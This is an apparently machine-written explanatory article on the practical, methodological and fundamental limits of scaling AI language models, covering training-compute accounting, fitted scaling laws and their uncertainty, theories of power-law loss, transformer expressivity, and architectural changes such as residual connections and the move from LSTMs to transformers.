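# Fundamental and practical limits on scaling AI models

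## What is being scaled, and what counts as a limit?

Scaling an AI model means training it with more parameters, data and computation while keeping its basic design largely the same. Most research on the limits of scaling concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Nearly all of these use a design called the transformer. The first transformer, in 2017, had 213 million parameters, and three years later OpenAI built GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists intermediate models with 1.5, 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters.

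Developers kept going because the returns were predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or computation grew, provided the other two were not limiting factors. Changing the network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

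Scaling can reach a limit because a developer runs short of one of the three ingredients, or because the training method no longer turns them into a better model even when all three are plentiful.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and "model size", written N, is how many parameters it has. A token is a word fragment, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and D is the number of tokens a model trains on. The main dataset of Kaplan and colleagues held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations).

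A simple rule ties the three together:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Training then uses a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, which together add four operations. One finds how the error depends on the parameter, and the other finds how it depends on the incoming value, which is needed to correct the preceding layer. The compute for a training run is therefore six times the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens. Inference, which means running a finished model to produce output, needs only the forward pass and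 so takes about 2N operations per token.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying six by both numbers gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten years to do this training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's compute for a model with 40% as many parameters.

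The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the earlier ones. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention adds a fraction n/(12w) to the compute of the forward pass, where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and w is its width (how many numbers it uses to represent one token). For a width of 4,096 and a text of 2,048 tokens, the addition is 4%. For a text of 100,000 tokens, attention would take twice as much compute as everything the rule counts, and 6ND would be far too low. The rule is accurate at ordinary training lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate.

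Differences in counting cause errors of a similar size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Chinchilla at 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP because it counts 1.34 trillion tokens. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, published figures range from 5.46 to 6.3 × 10²³. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The choice makes little difference in large models, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) identifies it as a source of systematic error in small ones. A compute figure for a well-documented model is probably accurate to within 10 or 20 percent, which is enough for most purposes here because the quantities compared differ by factors of ten or more.

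GPT-3 and Chinchilla are dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. In a mixture of experts, parts of the network have many alternative versions, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a given token uses are called active parameters, and N in 6ND counts only these. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, reports that one such model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text, about 31 times as much. The mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because the computer must still hold all 400 billion parameters.

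| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 9,000 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as Chinchilla but took more compute to train, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how far a developer has scaled.

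### Loss, and the two stages of training

Kaplan and colleagues' curves track a quantity called loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, so lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two measures as equivalent. He also treats prediction and compression as the same task, since anyone who can predict a text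 well can store it in fewer bits.

Loss measures the result of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and the training procedure scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. RL uses slightly more compute per token than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N for generating each token of an attempt and 6N for training on it, for a total of 8N, plus another 2N if the method compares the attempt with a fixed reference copy of the model.

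Pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, according to the research group Epoch AI, but a stage's share of compute is a poor guide to what it contributes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, reinforcement learning (RL) used a fifth as much compute as the pretraining before it and raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so it could not reflect any of that gain. Evidence that this loss has stopped improving would therefore show a limit on pretraining, but any conclusion about RL would need separate evidence.

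### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens or compute. Researchers obtain it by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong about the next token, and its loss would be E, the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the added loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters, since a finite network can represent only some of the patterns in language. The data term, B/D^β, is the further loss from stopping training after D tokens, before the model becomes the best possible transformer of its size.

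Any model's loss can be split into these pieces without making an assumption, but Hoffmann and colleagues also assumed that the size and data terms follow power laws. They motivated this with theory about simpler networks, then checked it against their own training runs. The power laws are an empirical regularity and are not guaranteed to hold beyond the range of models tested.

Both terms shrink slowly. With the exponents from that fit, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens, using ten times as many parameters cuts the size term to 46% of its previous value, and using ten times as many tokens cuts the data term to 52%. Neither change affects the other term. Under C ≈ 6ND, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens with the same compute, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must divide it between parameters and tokens. The division that gives the lowest loss is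 called compute-optimal.

### Three kinds of limit

Limits on scaling fall into three kinds, depending on what would have to change to move them. A practical limit would move with more chips, data, electricity, money or time. A limit of a training method would not move with more of these, but would with a different way of training. A fundamental limit follows from mathematics or physics, and nothing a developer could buy or invent would move it.

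Practical limits are hard to tell from fundamental ones because a limit can look fundamental until someone changes the method. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives several examples from the history of computer chips. For years manufacturers made processors faster by raising the clock rate, the number of steps a chip takes per second, but faster clocks produce more heat. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because cooling it would have been too awkward. This was a practical limit, which more expensive cooling could have raised somewhat, but anyone who equated computing speed with clock rate might well have concluded that computers could not get much faster. Instead of raising the clock rate further, manufacturers put several slower processors on one chip and divided the work among them.

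The rule C ≈ 6ND is an example of a limit of a training method. If every token uses every parameter, a model with 30 times the parameters needs 30 times the compute for each token, however many chips are available. A mixture of experts avoids this limit because each token uses only some of the parameters.

Even a limit derived from a law of physics can be wrong if the derivation relies on a false assumption. Diffraction prevents a lens from focusing light to an arbitrarily small spot, and by the usual formula a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should print nothing finer than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers used that laser for the 45-nanometre generation of chips, then for 22 and eventually 14, by deliberately distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the intended shape. The law of diffraction still holds, but the calculated limit also assumed that the stencil looked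 like the finished pattern.

Some limits do pass the test. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and no amount of money can reduce it. The principle applies only to erasing, so it doesn't limit the "reversible" computers researchers have studied, which keep all their information. Although the limit is fundamental, it is also too low to matter for now. Under Landauer's principle, a chip with a billion logic gates, each erasing a bit a billion times a second, would need at least about 3 milliwatts, while Markov estimated that chips with fewer gates use between 0.1 and 100 watts.

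A single working counterexample is enough to show that a limit is not fundamental. Years of failed attempts to get past a limit do not prove that it is fundamental; that requires a derivation, which applies only where its assumptions hold. The same statement can also describe different kinds of limit. For example, "There is too little text to train a larger model" describes a practical limit if the developer could buy or commission more text, and a limit of the training method if another method could learn more from the existing text.

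### The binding constraint

Several limits on scaling exist at once, and growth stops at the first one it reaches, called the binding constraint. The others have no effect until that one is relaxed.

Suppose a developer can use 10²⁴ FLOP for training, has 1 trillion tokens of usable text to go through once, and has enough memory for a dense model of 100 billion parameters. Training the largest possible model on all the text takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which leaves two fifths of the compute unused, so buying faster chips would be a waste of money. Then the developer finds another trillion tokens. Training the same model on all 2 trillion would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so compute runs out at about 1.67 trillion tokens. The binding constraint has changed from data to compute, even though the amount of compute available is the same.

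The effect on loss is more gradual. Kaplan and colleagues found that adding parameters while holding the data fixed, or the reverse, gives diminishing returns. This follows from the scaling law. If the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.05, while ten times as many tokens would lower it by about 0.12.

In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) survey techniques for saving data, memory and compute, and find that an improvement in one frequently creates a bottleneck elsewhere. For example, choosing training text more carefully saves compute during training, but the selection itself can take a lot of memory or time. They also report that memory, rather than raw compute, is often the binding constraint in fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished model with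 a small dataset.

Two developers can face different binding constraints at the same time, since one may have plenty of chips but too little text while the other has plenty of text but too few chips. A slowdown in growth is evidence that some constraint is binding, but it doesn't show which one. An estimate of how far one input could grow, such as the number of chips that factories can make by a certain year, gives only an upper bound on scaling, because a shortage of another input may keep scaling below that level.

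## Does a model's loss stop falling as it grows?

In published experiments, a language model's loss keeps falling as parameters (N), text (D) and compute grow together, but each improvement requires a larger increase in them than the one before. The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β implies that the loss will keep falling toward the irreducible loss E without ever reaching it. Actual losses could still depart from the formula if researchers have misjudged the constants or if the power laws hold only over a limited range.

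### The unpredictability of text

A sentence that begins "She put the keys on the" could continue with "table", "counter" or "shelf". If each had a probability of one third, the best possible prediction would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, at that word. A larger model could do no better, because the preceding text doesn't determine the next word. E is the average of this unavoidable loss over a whole corpus, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text".

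The irreducible loss, E, depends on the corpus. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.03 on chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, which suggests that code is much more predictable than conversation. E also depends on how much context the model has when it makes a prediction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates the uncertainty in a model's task into a part that more context would resolve and a part that remains because the task itself is ambiguous. Supplying a relevant document can therefore lower E without making the model larger.

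Nobody can measure E directly, since that would take a perfect predictor. Researchers instead estimate it as the loss the fitted formula gives when N and D are infinite. The largest models in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues had about 16 billion parameters, so their value of E is an extrapolation far beyond any model they trained.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) exposed the weakness of that extrapolation in *Chinchilla Scaling*, when they tried to reproduce the constants. They did not have the original results, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their best fit differed from the original, most of all in E and the data term.

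| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β (tokens) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

One cause was rounding. The original paper gives β as 0.28, and dropping the remaining digits inflates the data term by about 13% for a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The larger cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the fitting software stopped before it had found the best constants. The same mistake made their confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

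The correction did not change their practical advice. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice after testing how the results respond to changes in the analysis.

The floor is much less certain than the advice. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well inside the range of the experiments, both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla they predict 1.92 and 1.97, and for an infinite model 1.69 and 1.82. The predictions can separate like this because a curve with a low floor and a gentle slope can almost match one with a high floor and a steep slope over the range where there are data, but not beyond it.

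Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such curves can diverge. They took four sets of training runs from the literature and fitted each by the standard method. Then they looked for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit, but better fitting does not remove the problem. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75.

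A loss curve that appears to flatten is weak evidence of a floor. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists other causes that can look the same over a short range, including a temporary shortage of data, an optimization problem, and skills that the model will acquire only later. If longer training restores the earlier slope, the cause was temporary. Evidence for a true floor would have to cover a wide range of compute and show differently designed models converging on the same loss.

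### What ten times the compute buys

Both sets of constants agree on the general shape of the curve. To see what compute buys, suppose a developer with a fixed budget makes a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens. The size term, A/N^α, falls by about α percent, and the data term, B/D^β, rises by about β percent. At the compute-optimal split the gain and the loss cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

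Combining this with C ≈ 6ND shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either result back into its own term gives the same power of C, so the whole reducible loss shrinks as

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones, so ten times the compute removes about 30% or 34% of the reducible loss, respectively.

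By the corrected fit, 1.817 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 is irreducible, which leaves 0.157 that a better model could remove. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.921, a hundred times to 1.886, and a thousand times to 1.863. Each tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains keep shrinking but do not stop at any model size.

Loss stops falling when a developer enlarges the model without adding data. The formula predicts a plateau at E + B/D^β. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) found that real networks can do worse, because a model with too many parameters for its data fits chance features of the training examples. Bryant and Liu trained simple networks repeatedly on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and the best had about 250,000 parameters. Larger networks had a higher loss on new images, even when each was scored at its best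 point in training. In their proposed formula, a finite dataset has a loss floor above E that falls only when the dataset grows.

### Why loss follows a power law

A fitted curve describes models that researchers have already trained, and only an explanation of the curve can justify expecting larger models to follow it. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues give an influential geometric explanation in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). They treat each input as a point in space and assume that nearby points have similar correct answers. Real inputs lie on a surface whose number of dimensions, d, is smaller than that of the whole space. The model in effect divides this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

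On a d-dimensional surface, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many of them, and so 2^d times as many parameters or training examples. If the model fits a straight line within each region, its error falls with the square of the width, and a loss based on squared error falls with the fourth power. The loss is then proportional to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters or training examples. On a 12-dimensional surface, 4,096 times the parameters would cut the loss by a factor of 16, an exponent of one third. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the 4/d relationship on artificial tasks where they had set d. On standard image datasets, where they had to estimate d, the match was less clear.

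This case is called resolution-limited, because the loss depends on how finely the model can divide the surface, and it applies to whichever resource is scarce. The variance-limited case applies to the resource that is already plentiful. A model that learns from D random examples makes errors with a variance proportional to 1/D, so if parameters are the bottleneck, the remaining benefit of extra data shrinks in proportion to 1/D, regardless of the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two cases occur together rather than as successive phases of scaling. At any moment, the bottleneck resource has the smaller, data-dependent exponent and the plentiful one has the larger exponent, which is why adding more of the plentiful resource soon stops helping.

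On this account, the power law should last as long as dividing the data more finely reveals new structure. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) worked out what happens after that in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their model is a linear regression on artificial data generated from M hidden features, whose importance declines as a power law. While the numbers of parameters and examples are both well below M, the loss behaves as it does in language models, including a plateau when only one of the two increases.

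The paper's abstract also describes a plateau when the structure runs out, but in the paper's solution, the loss falls faster once parameters and examples both exceed M. If the training answers are exact, the loss drops abruptly to zero. If they contain random errors, it falls in proportion to 1/D, which would be faster than the power law before it because the exponents of language models are well below 1. Whether language behaves like this model is unknown, because nobody has found its equivalent of M, and Maloney and colleagues had seen no sign of the change in experiments on language models.

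Neither theory predicts the exponent for a particular body of text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it when data are the bottleneck, using two quantities measured in the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−r). The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. With n tokens of context, uncertainty about that token exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount that shrinks roughly as n^(−g).

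A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from coincidence. In a corpus of D tokens, coincidences have a strength of about D^(−1/2), so the longest distance at which a model can detect correlations is D^(1/(2r)). Using that much context leaves an excess loss of

L − E ∝ D^(−g/(2r))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and r = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Ten times the data should therefore remove 35% of the excess loss for TinyStories and 28% for Wikipedia. When they trained small transformers from scratch on each collection, the measured slopes matched the predictions within the margin of error over most of the range tested.

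These tests are good evidence for the mechanism at small scale. The models in them could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and process more than 100,000 at a time. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction used only the rate for shorter distances. The exponent could therefore change once a corpus is large enough for a model to learn from correlations beyond 32 tokens.

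The exponent may also depend on the network. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) got a steeper loss curve by adding layers to a transformer partway through training. Researchers have generally assumed that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the growing one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their fit projects a ratio of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but this extrapolates across almost four orders of magnitude and is open to the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei describe. If the trend holds, loss falls slowly partly because of the training method, and not only because of the nature of language.

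### Do small exponents amount to a wall?

In *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), the physicists Coveney and Succi accept that the loss keeps falling, but argue that a curve this shallow is a barrier in practice. They start from the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, which lie between 0.05 and 0.095, and round up to 0.1. With that exponent, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. By comparison, a simulation that averages random samples needs four times as many samples to halve its error, and specialists already consider that slow. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for scientific work with any reasonable amount of resources.

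Critics have replied that the 2020 formula's exponents are small partly because it leaves out irreducible loss. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that including this floor doesn't change their conclusion, because the floor is fixed and a model's total loss falls more slowly in percentage terms as it gets closer to it. They are right about total loss. By the corrected constants, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower its total loss by less than 3%.

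But total loss is a poor measure of a model's errors when over 90% of it comes from the unpredictability of the text. By the corrected fit, halving the part that a model can remove takes 49 times the compute, which is expensive but far less than 1,024 times. Cutting that part to an eighth would take more than 100,000 times the compute. Coveney and Succi's argument still holds in this weaker form, as a practical limit set by what developers can afford.

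A more serious objection is that loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Coveney and Succi themselves call it a "pseudo-metric" and say that a falling loss does not necessarily show better predictions. A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or impossible to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on solving a problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.039, less than it would fall with ten times Chinchilla's compute.

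For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla and Gopher with similar amounts of compute, and the corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.03 lower. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test with exam questions from 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The gain was uneven, and in college mathematics Chinchilla scored 32% against Gopher's 37%.

Ability can also rise steeply because most tasks need many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 61%. Researchers disagree about how much these steep rises mean. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showing that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly under a different scoring method. Others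 reply that it is still hard to predict when a jump will appear and on which measures. A score that counts only fully completed tasks is often the relevant one for someone who needs the whole task done.

One reply to Coveney and Succi uses the same arithmetic. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish with a given chance of success. If that rate fell only in proportion to the reducible loss, each doubling would require 49 times the compute. The disagreement therefore depends on whether errors on useful tasks fall faster than the reducible loss. R1-Zero's gains in competition mathematics, which do not show up in pretraining loss, suggest that reinforcement learning can make them do so.

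### What a single pass cannot compute

The limits described so far are estimates from data or results about simplified models, but one theorem applies to transformers themselves. A transformer processes all the tokens it has read in parallel, one layer after another, so the number of layers limits how many steps that each depend on the one before it can take before it produces a token. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Making a layer wider lets it do more work in parallel but does not add a step.

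William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) for transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose arithmetic uses a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that a computer can reproduce anything such a transformer computes in one pass, using working memory that also grows only logarithmically. Complexity theorists call the set of problems solvable with this little memory L, and the set solvable in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time P.

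Every problem in L is also in P. If some problems in P are not in L, no such transformer can solve the hardest problems in P in a single pass. One of these problems is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit of logic gates, where each gate may depend on the results of many earlier ones. Widening the network does not help unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, and a network that wide could be little more than a huge table of answers.

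The conclusion rests on the assumption that L and P are different. Most complexity theorists believe this, but it was still unproved when Merrill and Sabharwal published their theorem. Proving it would make the limit unconditional, and disproving it would remove this argument for the limit. Even if the assumption is true, the theorem does not give the input length at which a particular model will fail, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. A large model may handle every circuit its users give it.

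The limit also disappears when the model can write intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it produces goes back in as input, so it can compute one gate, write down the result, and read that result on the next pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer allowed a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem in P. These steps require more inference compute. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters that wrote one token for each of 10,000 gates would use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as an immediate answer.

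The theorem therefore limits only one way of using a transformer, and adding layers also relaxes the limit. It still matters for pretraining loss, because much written text gives the result of a long calculation without the working, and a model in pretraining must predict that result in a single pass. A perfect predictor would do the calculation and have no loss on the result, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers may be unable to, no matter how many parameters its developer adds by widening it. On such text, its loss could level off above E.

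## When has the training method itself stopped scaling?

More layers give a network more consecutive steps of computation, but until 2015 a network with too many layers often performed worse than a shallower one. Researchers had enough chips and data to train the deeper network but lacked a training method that could make use of the extra layers. Similar problems later arose with long texts, wide layers and long runs of reinforcement learning (RL), and in each case extra resources helped again only after the method changed.

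### Networks with too many layers

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this most clearly in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained networks with 20 and 56 layers to classify small photographs, and the 56-layer network made more errors, both on new images and on the images it had trained on. The worse results on the training images rule out overfitting, in which a network does badly on new images because it has fitted chance features of its training set, as large networks often do.

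The result is odd because a 56-layer network can do anything a 20-layer one can. Copying the 20 trained layers and setting the other 36 to pass their input on unchanged would produce identical answers. Parameters at least as good as the shallow network's therefore existed, but training failed to find them. On a larger dataset, tripling the number of training steps did not help. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted the usual explanation, that the error signal fades to nothing on its way back to the early layers, because they measured the signal and found that it had not faded. They guessed that very deep networks learn exponentially slowly, but left the cause open.

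Their remedy was a shortcut around every two or three layers. If x is the input to such a block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the block outputs F(x) + x instead of F(x). A block that ought to change nothing would otherwise have to learn to reproduce its input through several layers. With the shortcut, called a residual connection, it only needs parameters close to zero. The addition needs no extra parameters and almost no compute. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, it reversed the effect of depth:

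| Layers | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

A 152-layer version brought the error down to 21.43%. On the smaller photographs, He and colleagues trained a network with 1,202 layers. Its error on the training images was below 0.1%, but on new images it made more errors than a 110-layer network (7.93% against 6.43%). They blamed overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images. The main limit was now the amount of data rather than the training method.

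Transformers have had residual connections since 2017, and GPT-3 stacks 96 layers with them. One weakness of this remedy is that, in the usual design, each block adds its output to a running total that grows with depth, so later blocks change the total by a smaller and smaller fraction. Chen and colleagues rescaled the total between groups of layers and added back the output of an early group. A standard transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to match their result at 10²⁰ FLOP, and the advantage grew with scale.

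RL networks for controlling simulated robots stayed shallow for much longer, typically at two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) scaled them to 1,024 layers. The robots had to reach a given goal, for example by crossing a maze, with no demonstrations to copy. The method used residual connections, but the learning signal mattered too. Many RL methods train a network to estimate future reward, which gives it little to learn from when most attempts earn none. Wang and colleagues instead trained theirs to tell whether a situation came later in the same attempt or from a different one, so even failed attempts provided examples.

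With 64 layers instead of 4, the robots spent two to five times as long near the goal in tasks with a mechanical arm, and over 50 times as long in some tasks with a humanoid figure. The gains came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault the wall of a maze. When Wang and colleagues added layers to standard reward-estimating methods, performance stayed the same or got worse. Extra layers also helped little when networks learned from a fixed set of recordings.

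In a further experiment that suggests why, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on attempts made by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow, because it had explored too little of the maze for either to learn from. Training became unstable at 1,024 layers, so they used only 512 for the part that chooses actions and kept 1,024 for the part that evaluates them. They stopped there because they ran out of compute.

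### Reading one token at a time

Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. It computes each new state from the previous state and the next token, so it can't process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it. AI chips are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and a sequential calculation leaves most of that capacity idle. Developers could keep a chip busier by processing many texts in parallel, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that memory limits how many long texts fit on the chip at once.

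Vaswani and colleagues' transformer dropped the hidden state and used attention to compare tokens directly. In training the whole text is already known, so a transformer can predict every token at the same time, as long as each prediction uses only the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, a recurrent layer needs n sequential steps, while an attention layer needs a fixed number regardless of length. By their count, the total work grows as n²w for attention and nw² for recurrence, where w is the network's width, so attention takes less work when n is smaller than w. The gain in parallelism applies to training and to reading a prompt, but a transformer still writes its output one token at a time.

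The larger of the two main models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight chips. On a standard English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much training compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also found a difference in accuracy when they trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text and compared them at equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage just as well, but fell behind on later ones. This is consistent with a difference in design that faster chips would not have changed: in an LSTM, information from the first token has to survive every later update of the hidden state, whereas attention reaches back to that token in one step.

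The older LSTM's scaling limit does not apply to all recurrent networks. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) tested a redesigned LSTM that can process a training text in parallel. At equal training compute, this model reached a lower loss than a transformer at every text length tested. Its lead widened as texts grew longer, because the compute that attention requires rises with the square of the length.

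### Improvements that depend on scale

The change from LSTMs to transformers also shows why it is hard to say how much a new method helps. Researchers often express the improvement as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same loss. This multiplier is the same at every scale if the new method only lowers the loss curve, but it grows with scale if the new method makes the curve steeper.

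Suppose the reducible loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.08) under an old method and C^(−0.10) under a new one. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The ratio of the old method's compute to the new one's therefore grows as C^0.25, which is a factor of about 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute and a factor of 10 for a 10,000-fold increase. So a method that barely helps in a small experiment could be essential in a large training run.

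Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for improvements of this kind. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. To reach a loss of 5.3, which is poor even for a small model, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. They then removed four later refinements from the transformer, including the modern forms of normalization and position encoding. This shifted the loss curve but hardly changed its slope, so these refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. Most of the refinements they tested individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

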